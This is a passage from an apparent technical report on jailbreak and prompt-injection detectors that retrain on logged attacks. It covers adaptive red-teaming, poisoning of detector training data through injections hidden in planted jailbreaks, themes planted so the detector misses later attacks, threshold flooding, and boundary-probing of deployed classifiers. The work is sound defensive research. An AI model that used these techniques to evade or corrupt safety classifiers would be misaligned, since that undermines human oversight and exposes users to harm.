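There is less evidence about the third symptom. When Shire and Kim retrained their two neural detectors with 419 extra harmless lookalikes, F1 on the ordinary test hardly changed. On unfamiliar subjects, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT. These losses are not much larger than the variation between training runs, so they are a reason to check other updates but don't prove a general problem.

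Li and colleagues found much greater damage when developers retrained the main model itself to resist prompt injections. They put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. Before retraining, Llama 3 correctly answered 68% of the first questions and 62% of the second. After retraining with StruQ, it correctly answered 60% of the first questions but only 5% of the second, and refused 90% of the second. Injected instructions often come late in the prompts used for training, so the model apparently learned to reject whatever comes last. They also report that retrained models lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, but those averages appear to combine both positions, so much of that loss probably comes from the same effect.

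A separate detector can't damage the main model's answers in this way, although it can still block the prompt. To catch a drop in the detector's performance, engineers can keep the test prompts from every earlier attack and compare each new version's score on each attack family with the best score of any previous version. Sangfor compares each new version only with the last one.

### Testing on held-out families and later periods

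Suppose a log contains 5,000 jailbreaks, 1,000 from each of five families. An engineer sets aside 1,000 of them at random for testing and trains a detector on the rest. It catches 980 of the test jailbreaks, or 98%. The engineer then trains another detector on four of the families and tests it on the fifth, where it catches 600 of 1,000, or 60%.

The 98% detection rate is a reasonable forecast for attacks that use the five known methods. The 60% rate is a rough forecast for the first days of a new method, before anyone has retrained the detector. If 900 of next month's 1,000 attacks use known methods and 100 use a new one, the engineer should expect 18 misses from the first group and 40 from the second. The detector would still catch 94.2% of all attacks, but the new method would account for more than two-thirds of the misses.

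The 60% is much less certain than the 98%. All 1,000 test prompts use the same method, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,000 for predicting the next method. Holding out each family in turn might give catch rates of 95%, 85%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the rate for the next new family could fall anywhere in that range or below it. Neither test measures false alarms, because neither contains a harmless prompt.

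The result also depends on how the engineer defines a family. If "Dev Mode v2" and a close imitation count as separate families, holding out one leaves the other in the training data, and the test becomes too easy. Fomin warns of the same problem with datasets that share a method.

Time-ordered testing doesn't require engineers to define attack families. For example, they can train on everything logged up to the end of June, using only the labels they had by then, and test on July. They then move the cut-off forward a month and repeat. With a random split, the detector can train on jailbreaks written after some of the test prompts arrived. Testing on a later period also includes changes in harmless traffic, which testing on a held-out attack family does not.

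The weakness of time-ordered testing is that most attacks in a later month may repeat those from earlier months. The self-trained version of Piet and colleagues' detector did very well when tested on later months, but it caught few of the attacks from two unfamiliar generators. An operator needs time-ordered tests to estimate performance in a typical month, and also tests on held-out attack families to see how bad an unusual month could be.

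### Paired harmless examples

Sangfor pairs attacks with similar harmless prompts, which is the obvious remedy for over-defence. Shire and Kim tested this kind of remedy directly by adding 419 harmless lookalikes to their training data. The lookalikes and the 600 difficult test prompts were both written for the purpose, but no prompt appeared in both sets.

| Harmless prompts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
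|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written lookalikes | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public lookalikes | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The false alarms almost disappeared on prompts like the ones the researchers had added. On prompts from public collections, DeBERTa did not improve, and DistilBERT's improvement was too inconsistent across five training runs to be statistically significant. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no clear difference. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' own harmless prompts, which is another form of overfitting.

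This result should lower confidence in Sangfor's sharp fall in false alarms on role-play, and in any other result where the developers produced both the paired examples and part of the test. General techniques for making a classifier ignore the source of its data did not help much either. The seven that Fomin tried had effects on the stricter test ranging from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7.

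Shire and Kim did not test harmless examples drawn from real prompts like those in their public set. An operator could try this by training on false alarms that reviewers have confirmed, such as the legal researcher's request, and holding some out for testing. This version of the remedy seems more promising, but it depends on people reviewing flagged prompts.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these tests includes an attacker who responds to the detector. PIDS-Bench uses a fixed set of attacks, and held-out families come from attackers who were trying to beat something else. Munirathinam reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences most of the time with attacks adapted to each one. A high score on fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence of safety against a determined attacker. Even the modest alterations in Peng and colleagues' experiments removed much of the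 benefit of fine-tuning.

An evaluation should let the attacker see how the defence responds and try again, and it should report the number of tries. In the invented example, the detector caught 60% of attacks from the new family. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

Developers can also put such an attacker into the training process. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a guard that protects web agents, AI systems that browse and act on websites for a user. The guard checks the text and a screenshot of each page for prompt injections. It was trained first on about 177,600 examples, roughly half of them harmless, and then on attacks that address the guard itself, for example by claiming that the page is safe.

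In the last stage, an attacking language model writes an injection for a particular page, and a validator discards it if it is too weak or doesn't serve the attacker's goal. If the guard catches the injection, the attacking model gets up to four more tries, with a record of what failed and what worked on the same site. The guard then trains on the injections that got through and on harmless pages, and the attacking model starts again on the improved guard. The researchers ran this cycle three times.

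They tested the result on new websites and gave the attacker ten tries at each case. The last stage cut the attacker's success rate from 28.8% to 5.6% of cases against the smaller version of the guard, and from 21.9% to 3.1% against the larger one. Both versions already caught more than 99% of fixed attacks before this stage, so a fixed test would have shown almost none of the improvement. False alarms stayed at or below 0.35% of the steps agents took on 802 harmless tasks.

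The main weakness of this test is that its attacks came from the same model and procedure as the training attacks, so the guard may have learned patterns specific to that attacker. Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a different attacking model and an outside framework, PIArena, on 1,700 text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Attacks succeeded against the guard in about 3% of cases, compared with 46% to 92% against three other defences.

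That is the best evidence here that training against an adaptive attacker can also work against attacks that the attacker didn't generate. However, the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate for harmless documents in that test, so a guard that flagged almost any unfamiliar text would also have scored well. It also doesn't report results for the guard without its last training stage, so the success might be due more to the large initial dataset.

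The guard still failed on some attacks that closely matched the user's request. In one case, a user asked an agent to find ten used bicycles in Berlin for under €200. The attacker added a box to the page that looked like a search feature and listed ten invented bicycles, and the guard classified the page as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that a guard strict enough to catch that box would also flag more of the genuine recommendation boxes on shopping sites.

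## Attackers who plant material in the logs

A defence that learns from attacks lets attackers write part of its training data. Poisoning means planting material in that data so that the detector learns the wrong rule. An attacker may be able to do this just by sending prompts to the service, without breaking into the operator's systems.

Attackers may poison the logs to make the detector block harmless users. If someone fills the log with jailbreaks written in legal language, the detector's next version might treat legal language as a warning sign and block legal researchers whatever they ask. Attackers may also want the detector to miss later attacks, for example by teaching it that prompts about gardening are always safe and then hiding harmful requests in such prompts.

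Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) draws the same distinction for spam, separating attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. It cites a 2004 test in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one trial and from 94% to 84% in another.

### Spam filters and anomaly detectors

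Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a filter that gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the score is

*N*_H *N*_S(*w*) / (*N*_H *N*_S(*w*) + *N*_S *N*_H(*w*)),

where *N*_S and *N*_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and *N*_S(*w*) and *N*_H(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. Suppose a company has 5,000 of each, and the word "tender" appears in two spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing "tender", the score rises to 0.83, and genuine messages about tenders start to look like spam.

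The researchers sent messages that each contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When these made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% is a share of messages, and it understates how much of the text came from the attack. When attack messages made up 2% of the set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined.

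A narrower attack targeted one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who added 300 messages to a 5,000-message inbox and could guess 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified the target in 60% of cases. The experiment covered only 20 targets.

In these experiments, every planted message really was spam and was labelled correctly, so careful labelling would not have helped. The same applies to an attack log, because a planted jailbreak can be a real one.

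Automatically written rules have the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that wrote blocking rules for computer worms. A machine first behaved suspiciously enough for Autograph to flag it, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests. The rules Autograph wrote from that traffic also blocked the legitimate requests. A language model that writes regular expressions from logged jailbreaks could likewise produce rules that block legitimate prompts.

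In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the other aim, making a detector miss attacks. Their detector learned normal network traffic and flagged departures from it, so an attacker could add traffic to the training data until a planned attack no longer stood out. The attacker can avoid any sudden change by adding slightly more each week. Triggers that flag unusual prompts seem open to the same trick, since someone could send harmless prompts in the style of a planned attack until that style counts as ordinary.

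#### How far an attacker can shift an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated a limit on this kind of shift. Their detector represents each item as a point, keeps a running average of recent points, and flags anything farther from that average than a set radius. Each new point has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, where *n* is the number of points averaged.

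The attacker's best strategy is to place every point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to eventually accept. Each planted point then moves the average by 1/*n* of a radius, so with *n* at 1,000, 180 planted points move it by 0.18 radii. An attacker who controls all the incoming data can keep doing this indefinitely.

Honest data pulls the average back. Suppose the attacker controls a share ν of the incoming points and has already moved the average by *D* radii. An honest point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average, so the expected movement per point is

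(ν − (1 − ν)*D*) / *n*.

This reaches zero when *D* = ν / (1 − ν), and the attacker can't expect to get any farther, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii with 5% of the data, 0.18 with 15%, and a full radius with half.

Kloft and Laskov compared these limits with 20 real exploits against web servers. By their calculation, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get the exploits accepted. They simulated one exploit predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

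The bound assumes that honest traffic does not drift, and it applies to a simple average, not to a neural detector. More importantly, ν is the attacker's share of the training data. In the invented service, attacks are 0.1% of traffic, so attackers could barely move an average over all traffic. But a detector retrained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts gets half its examples from attackers, directly or through generated variants, and one person may have written every example of a new jailbreak.

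### Rapid Poison

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, measured how poisoning can affect rapid response, a defence in which a language model writes variants of observed jailbreaks for the detector to train on. They assumed that an attacker can add jailbreaks to the observed examples and edit their wording, as long as an automatic judge still accepts them as harmful attempts. They also assumed that the attacker can't change the harmless training data or any label.

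The researchers started with 300 jailbreaks from each of three strategies (PAIR, Crescendo and Cipher) and used Google's Gemini models to turn each set into 1,000 variants. They added 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat to make a training set of 6,000 items for Llama Guard 4, a detector with 12 billion parameters. Each observed jailbreak produced 3.33 variants on average, so 18 planted jailbreaks produced 60 training items, or 1% of the total.

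That 1% understates the attacker's role. The 18 planted examples were 2% of all the observed jailbreaks and 6% of those from PAIR, the strategy the attacker imitated. But the planted text did not always work, so some of the 60 items were ordinary variants and the true share of poisoned items was below 1%.

#### Why proliferation amplifies the attack

Each planted jailbreak contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. When the injection worked, that model wrote harmless text chosen by the attacker instead of a new jailbreak. The pipeline labels everything the model writes as an attack, so the detector trained on mislabelled harmless text. Proliferation therefore multiplied the attacker's material and let the attacker get text mislabelled despite the rule against changing labels.

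The injection caused most of the false alarms. When Huang and colleagues planted jailbreaks that contained a product's name but no injection, the detector flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless prompts about that product. With the injection, it flagged 95% of harmless prompts about ChatGPT.

The multiplier could also be much larger than 3.33. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the generator made 1,000 attempts at variants for each strategy, even when the defender had seen only one example. If that example were planted, it could affect all 1,000 attempts. An operator who responds to the first sighting of a jailbreak is therefore most exposed to an attacker who planted it.

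#### Blocking harmless users

The table shows how often poisoned detectors flagged harmless prompts. Without poisoning, the rates in these tests were close to zero.

| Target of the poisoning | Target prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in four other formats |
| Questions written in JSON, a format for structured data | 100% | 0.1% to 8% in four other formats |
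| Five academic subjects, attacked one at a time | 47% to 98% | 4.7% on average |
| Prompts that mention ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% for Claude and Gemini |
| Real programming tasks | 100% | 0% of general prompts |

The 98% rate was for questions about professional law, the kind our legal researcher would ask. The attacks on formats also worked on a set of questions the attacker had not used, which suggests that the detector had learned to flag the format itself.

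The results for ordinary prompts in general are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, but the detailed results give 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. Either rate would make a detector unusable, and the operator would notice within minutes.

A narrow attack is harder to notice. Suppose 0.5% of the harmless prompts in the invented service are legal questions. If a new detector flags 98% of them, the overall false positive rate rises from 1% to only about 1.5%. If the target is a small company that appears in 0.05% of prompts, the rate rises to about 1.05%, which looks like ordinary variation even though hardly anyone can get an answer about that company.

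The damage was narrower when the attacker knew what harmless data the defender used. In a separate test aimed at ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged 19% of prompts about Claude when the attacker and defender both took harmless text from WildChat, and 48% when the attacker took it from elsewhere. An operator's private data would be harder to imitate than a public collection, but *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an earlier study, points out that attackers who can't see the training data could use a similar dataset instead.

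#### Missing later attacks

For the other aim, Huang and colleagues planted material that taught the detector to treat an unrelated, harmless theme as a sign of safety. With one theme, the poisoned detector missed 96% of harmful requests that included it. When the theme was a popular series of novels, the poisoned detector missed 87% of harmful requests that referred to them, while a detector trained without poisoning missed 6%. The poisoned detector also missed 55% of PAIR jailbreaks rewritten around the novels, although the same update had trained it on PAIR jailbreaks.

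The detector had learned more than a fixed phrase, since a reworded version of the first theme, absent from the training data, evaded it at least as well as the original. Scattering characters' names through a PAIR jailbreak without fitting them into the story was much less effective, and the detector missed 14.7% of those prompts.

A release test could easily miss this flaw unless it covered the right theme, because the researchers trained each detector until it correctly classified at least 90% of validation prompts from every strategy. Planting the same material directly in the training set, without proliferation, also worked, including on a much smaller detector. The risk therefore applies to any operator who trains on unchecked log entries, whether or not a language model writes variants of them.

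The experiments used a published method and publicly available detectors, not a company's live system, which may have checks that this pipeline lacked. Only Gemini models wrote the variants, because GPT and Claude models refused the task. However, the injections were fixed and handwritten, and an attacker who could refine them might do better.

### Flooding the threshold

Attackers can distort a threshold even if the detector is never retrained. Suppose attacks are 0.1% of traffic, and an operator corrects detector scores for the current share of attacks and blocks any prompt with a corrected probability of being an attack of at least 0.50. An attacker then sends about 9,100 obvious jailbreaks a day, raising the apparent share to 1%.

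The correction now multiplies every prompt's odds by about 10.1. The blocking threshold is a corrected probability of 0.50, or odds of 1, so a prompt now reaches it with uncorrected odds of only 1/10.1, or 0.099. That is a probability of about 0.09, so the service blocks thousands of people whose prompts were only slightly suspicious.

A flood of prompts that score near 1 is no evidence that a prompt scoring 0.2 is an attack. An operator can reduce the flood's effect by counting near-identical prompts once, counting accounts instead of prompts, and limiting how far the estimated attack rate can move in a day. The daily limit matters most, because an attacker with thousands of accounts could still get past the first two measures.

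Attackers can also raise an online threshold. Under the rule described earlier, with a step size of 0.005 and a 1% target, each confirmed false alarm raises the threshold by 0.00495. About 80 prompts that look like attacks but that a reviewer would clear could raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. The service would then need labels for about 8,000 harmless prompts to bring it back down. Getting those labels would take about 12 minutes at a million prompts a day if the service treats every unflagged prompt as harmless, but over a week if it labels only 1,000 prompts a day.

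Choosing thresholds from poisoned data also causes problems. Nelson and colleagues tried resetting SpamBayes's two thresholds after an attack, reasoning that poisoning raises all scores but preserves their order. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam "unsure", even when planted messages made up only 1% of the training set.

Huang and colleagues note that a flood of false positives may force an operator to loosen the detection threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through. An attacker who wants to get past the detector could therefore start by causing it to flag other users' harmless prompts.

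### False alarms that deny service

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) blocked users without waiting for a detector to retrain. They assumed that an attacker could alter the template that a user's software adds to each request, for instance through a security flaw or a phishing email. They inserted about 30 characters of odd but innocent-looking text, which made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of requests.

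They also showed that 20 poisoned examples could make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of harmless prompts. The attacker in that test controlled the model's fine-tuning data. That access puts an attacker in a much stronger position than sending prompts to a public service does, and few outsiders have it.

The template attack becomes more serious if the service retrains its detector on its log. Every blocked request leaves an entry that pairs an innocent question with a high score. An operator who labels those entries as attacks would train the next detector on the victim's own questions, and that detector might keep blocking them after someone repairs the template. A web page could have a similar effect if it contained text that triggers the detector whenever an assistant reads the page.

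### Checking the examples and the variants

The most obvious protection is to screen logged jailbreaks for hidden instructions before a model writes variants of them. Huang and colleagues tested this with a small Gemini model. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned examples overall and 24.1% of the hardest type, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean jailbreaks.

If the screen cut 18 planted jailbreaks to two, about six poisoned items would still reach the training set. The researchers don't report whether that is enough to do damage. An attacker could compensate by planting about 175 jailbreaks, but that many would be conspicuous in a collection of 300. A determined attacker would more likely find wording that the screen misses.

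Discarding a suspicious example is safer than cleaning it. Attempts to remove the hidden instructions left 35% of the correctly detected examples empty and traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding also throws away 3.8% of clean jailbreaks, which does little harm when there are hundreds but may stop the response altogether when there is only one.

Another option is a generator that resists prompt injections. The researchers replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions in the material it processes. In the attack on professional law, false positives fell from 98% to 0%, but this result covers only one target and the same fixed injections. The researchers cite other work that has already broken SecAlign with stronger attacks. They also suspect that a model specialised in paraphrasing would write less useful variants than a leading general-purpose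 model.

Checking the variants after generation seems at least as promising. Both of the main attacks in *Rapid Poison* depend on harmless text entering the training set labelled as an attack, and a judge that reads each variant could reject such text regardless of the trick that produced it. Sangfor's update loop already checks every generated label in this way. Huang and colleagues mention such filters but did not test them, and they worry that a strict filter would also remove unusual jailbreaks, such as a request in Morse code that looks harmless to the judge. If the filter worked perfectly, attackers would have to fall back on real jailbreaks that mention their target. In the test on product names, these produced false positive rates of 6% to 9.5%, which are still bad but far lower than those from the main attacks.

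Sangfor's loop relies on human confirmation. Ming and colleagues say this makes it "hard to poison", but report no test of this. The protection depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checks only whether a logged prompt is a jailbreak will approve a poisoned one, because it is also a jailbreak. Reading the whole text would probably be enough to notice the handwritten injections used so far.

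Reviewers could also read a sample of the variants. In *Rapid Poison*, up to 60 of the 3,000 variants (2%) were poisoned. At that upper limit, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one, but might not recognise it. Honest generators also produce some harmless variants by mistake, like the "bomb" that warned a community of an emergency, so a single law question might look like an ordinary error. Several variants on the same subject should raise suspicion.

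### Limiting and undoing the damage

An operator can also limit how much any one source contributes to training. Kloft and Laskov's bound shows that an attacker with a small enough share of the data can't move the average far, however long the attack lasts. The operator might accept one example per account, cap the number of variants per example, and wait until several unrelated accounts have used a jailbreak before training on it. None of the studies here tested such limits on a jailbreak detector. Attackers can open more accounts, and 18 accounts would have been enough to supply the planted examples in *Rapid Poison*. Waiting for several accounts also gives up some of the speed that makes rapid response attractive.

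A clean reference set can expose a harmful update before release. Nelson and colleagues trained small versions of SpamBayes with and without each suspect message and compared their results on 50 other messages. Every message from the broad attack made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while an ordinary spam message added at most 4.4 such errors. A simple cut-off between the two caught all the broad attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. The cut-off failed against the narrow attack because the reference messages did not include the future email that the attacker wanted to block.

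That failure would probably carry over to a detector poisoned against one company or subject. A better test would be to run the old and new detectors on the same day's traffic and group the harmless prompts that only the new one flags. In the invented service, nearly 5,000 newly flagged legal questions would stand out, even though they barely change the overall rate. The comparison would not reveal a theme that makes the detector miss attacks, because attackers might not use that theme until after the release. Engineers could test old jailbreaks with many harmless themes added, but they would have to guess a theme close to the right one.

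If an update causes harm, the operator can restore an earlier version. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for a period, such as 24 hours, and measuring the false positive rate before the detector learns from it. If the rate exceeds a limit, the system stops learning and loads a safe earlier state. In their web traffic, a limit of 0.5% left the bound on the attacker's progress almost unchanged.

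Rollback works only if the operator can tell which data was bad. Sangfor's engineers can easily drop a bad version, but their training data accumulates from round to round. If they discovered a poisoned batch three updates later, they would have to remove it and train again. AdaptiveGuard keeps adjusting the same detector, so undoing an old update would also mean losing or repeating every update since.

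Attackers could even exploit rollbacks. If the system returns to last month's detector whenever false alarms rise, someone could bring back that detector's weaknesses by sending harmless prompts designed to set off alarms. Measuring false alarms on a fixed sample of trusted prompts, as well as on live traffic, would make this harder.

### Whether speed and resistance conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, strong generalisation and resistance to poisoning. This is plausible because a detector that can learn a new jailbreak from a handful of examples can also learn a false pattern from a handful. The ability to recognise a reworded attack also let the poisoned detector respond to a reworded theme.

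Older work on averages shows the same conflict more clearly. Kloft and Laskov cite an analysis by Nelson and Joseph of a detector that never discards old data. Each new item counts for less than the one before, so the number of planted items an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to shift the average. But the detector also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

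The experiments in *Rapid Poison* show that a pipeline fails badly when it uses its generator's output without checking it, but they don't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Using SecAlign in the paper's test removed the false positives without slowing the pipeline, at least against fixed injections. Kloft and Laskov's bound also allows a detector to keep learning while limiting what an attacker with a small share of the data can do.

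Resisting planted material seems to delay updates, though often by a tolerable amount. Human confirmation takes only two hours of each Sangfor update, and reading 100 variants might add another hour. An operator that needs to block a dangerous jailbreak sooner can use a stopgap, such as a lower threshold, until someone has checked the examples.

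## Attackers who watch how the defence changes

Attackers can exploit a changing defence without planting anything in its logs, because anyone who sends a prompt can see whether the service answers it.

### Information in refusals and updates

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the range of possibilities. If a threshold could equally well be any of 100 values, seven perfectly chosen prompts would be enough to find it, since 2⁷ is 128. Real attackers learn more slowly because they can't see the scores, so they don't know which prompt would split the range in half. The model may also refuse a prompt that the detector passed, so attackers can't be sure that a refusal came from the detector. They learn almost nothing from a refusal they fully expected, such as one for a plain request for a bomb recipe.

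However, a program can send a great many prompts. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report an automated attack that used only feedback on whether each prompt was flagged. It succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using accounts exempt from banning. They recommend monitoring across many queries.

Attackers can also learn from updates to the defence. Suppose the "Dev Mode v2" prompt works on Monday and fails every time on Wednesday. The attacker can infer that somebody noticed it and that the response took two days at most. If a reworded version still works, the attacker also learns that the new detector recognises the old wording better than the method. Someone who had planted material in the logs could compare results before and after an update to check whether the material had changed the defence.

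Operators still have good reason to update, because an update makes some of what attackers have learned out of date, while everything they learn about a fixed defence stays true. The operator needs to choose an update rule that still works reasonably well after attackers have studied it.

### A game in which the defender moves first

Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses the best reply. If *d* is the defender's rule and *r*(*d*) is the attacker's best reply to it, the defender should choose the *d* that minimises

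cost(*d*, *r*(*d*)).

A threshold fitted to last month's log minimises cost(*d*, last month's attacks) instead. The two answers can differ a lot, because a new threshold gives attackers a reason to change what they send.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this model to spam. An earlier model assumed that the filter's designer and the spammer choose at the same time, neither knowing the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer point out that this assumption fails when a spammer can test messages on the filter. In their version, the designer works out how a spammer would alter each message in response to a given filter, allowing for the drawbacks to the spammer of altering it, and picks the filter that performs best on the altered messages.

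They trained filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest part of four email collections and tested them on later mail. Where the difference was statistically significant, their best version beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5, but it beat the model with simultaneous choices only 16 times and lost 14. Most of the benefit seems to come from expecting spam to change, not from the order of moves. The test could reveal little about the order, though, because the spammers had sent all of this mail before the filters existed.

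Another version, which assumed that the spammer wanted to harm the filter as much as possible, did worse than the versions which assumed that the spammer only wanted mail delivered. Planning for the worst imaginable attacker can evidently produce a poorer defence than planning for a realistic one.

Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a defender with several computers, each with its own detector. They assumed that the attacker knows every threshold. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker chooses a set of computers *A*, and the defender's loss is

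*D*(*A*) × (the product of the miss rates of the detectors in *A*) + the cost of all false alarms,

where *D*(*A*) is the damage from an undetected attack. Attacking more computers can do more damage but gives more detectors a chance to raise the alarm.

The defender's best thresholds usually differ from one computer to the next. In an example with three computers, using the best single threshold made the defender's losses at least 8% higher than using separate thresholds chosen together. In a model of a water network with 18 sensors, the losses were at least 18% higher. Laszka and colleagues also prove that, under the best thresholds, every computer belongs to at least one of the attacker's best sets of targets. If attackers had no reason to target a computer, the defender could loosen its detector and reduce false alarms without increasing the damage from attacks.

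An AI service might have separate detectors for typed prompts, uploaded files and web pages. By the same argument, if attackers would never choose to attack through files, the file detector is probably too strict compared with the others. The operator would have to estimate the damage and error rates for each route, which is harder than in these examples.

More recent work applies the commitment game to language models. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats a jailbreaking conversation as a series of moves in this game, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses the game to protect published model weights.

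### When a random threshold helps

Attackers can exploit a fixed threshold by designing attacks that score just below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) proposed switching between thresholds at random, so that an attacker who knows the probability of each threshold still doesn't know which one will apply.

An invented example with the same kind of payoffs shows the effect. A service can use a lenient threshold of 0.8 or a strict one of 0.4. It loses 1 unit to false alarms under the lenient threshold and 6 under the strict one. An attacker can send a mild attack or a strong one. The mild attack scores just under 0.4 and always gets through, while the strong one scores just under 0.8 and gets through only when the threshold is lenient. The attacker gains 4 units from a mild attack and 10 from a successful strong one, and the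 service loses the same amount. If the service catches a strong attack, the attacker loses 2, perhaps the price of a new account.

If the service is always lenient, the attacker sends the strong attack, and the total loss is 1 + 10 = 11. If it is always strict, the attacker sends the mild one, and the total is 6 + 4 = 10.

Now let the service be strict with probability *q*. The strong attack is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q* to the attacker, or 10 − 12*q*. When *q* is 0.5, this equals the 4 units from a mild attack, so the attacker switches to the mild attack at that point (or just above it, to break the tie). The service then loses 3.5 units to false alarms and 4 to damage, or 7.5 in total. This gives the same protection as always being strict, with about half the extra false alarms.

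That calculation assumes the attacker tries only once, but people can usually resend the same prompt to a chat service. If failed tries carry no penalty and the service draws a new threshold each time, the attacker can repeat the strong attack until a threshold is lenient enough to let it through. The table includes this case.

| Rule | Attacker's best choice | False alarms | Damage | Total cost |
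|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | Strong | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Always strict | Mild | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Strict half the time, one try | Mild | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strict half the time, unlimited free tries | Strong | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

With free retries, the random rule is worse than either fixed one. Limiting retries recovers part of the benefit of randomising. If the service suspends an account after five failures, the strong attack fails on all five tries with probability *q*⁵, so the service has to be strict about 87% of the time to deter it. The overall loss is about 9.4, only slightly better than the 10 for a fixed strict threshold.

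A fixed strict threshold is also safer when one success would do great harm and the operator may have misjudged the attacker. An operator could reasonably randomise its defence against requests for rude jokes, but should not do so for requests about nerve agents. Suppose the attacker values a strong success at 20 instead of 10. Under the half-and-half rule, the strong attack is then worth 9 to the attacker, who prefers it. If the service loses 100 from each success, its expected loss is 3.5 + 50 = 53.5, compared with 10 under the fixed strict threshold.

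Lisý and colleagues tested their idea with error rates from a real network intrusion detector. On 34 of its error curves, the best random rule reduced the defender's expected losses by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. These reductions were calculated for an attacker who always makes the best choice, not measured on a live network. In one of the strategies, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags nearly 80% of harmless events. A network team might tolerate that many false alarms in a batch of alerts to investigate, but a chatbot that refused four in five harmless prompts for even an hour would lose users.

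Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove more generally that the best rule for choosing a classifier at random is never worse than the best fixed classifier. This is true almost by definition, since a random rule can pick the same classifier with probability 1. The result doesn't protect an operator who sets the wrong probabilities, and attackers in the paper's model choose once, without retries.

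They give two conditions under which randomising is strictly better. The best fixed rule must still make mistakes once people game it, and there must be two equally good fixed rules that call for different responses. They explain that some people can't game both rules at once. Randomising therefore seems to suit two different detectors better than two thresholds on one score, because a prompt that gets under the strict threshold also gets under the lenient one. An attack in unusual code, for example, might fool a detector trained on prompts but not one that reads the model's replies.

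Researchers still disagree about randomisation in general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) concludes that the defender must randomise among a small set of rules, each of which applies a threshold to the attacker's gain. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* notes conflicting findings on whether random classifiers resist attacks better than fixed ones. For a service that lets attackers retry easily, the argument against randomisation is stronger than the argument for it.

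### Ways to reveal less

The easiest measure is to make refusals uniform. If every blocked request gets the same message after the same delay, an attacker can't tell whether the prompt detector, the reply detector or the model refused it. The attacker still learns whether each prompt was blocked, but learns less about which part of the defence to work on. Honest users lose the same information, so our legal researcher would not know whether to reword the request, remove an attached file or give up.

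The first threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage design is also hard to observe, because crossing it leads to a second automated check and not directly to a refusal. This holds only if the second check adds no noticeable delay.

Operators can also delay updates and release them in batches. If 20 changes go live together every Monday, an attacker whose prompt stops working can't easily tell when the operators noticed it or which change stopped it. But the attacker still learns that the prompt no longer works.

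Slow updates can let attackers use a jailbreak many more times. Suppose they use a new jailbreak 200 times a day. If the operator patches it after a day, they use it about 200 times. With weekly updates, a jailbreak that appears at a random point in the week goes unpatched for 3.5 days on average, so they use it about 700 times. This assumes that the fix is always ready for the next release. If preparing it takes a day, the average rises to about 900 uses.

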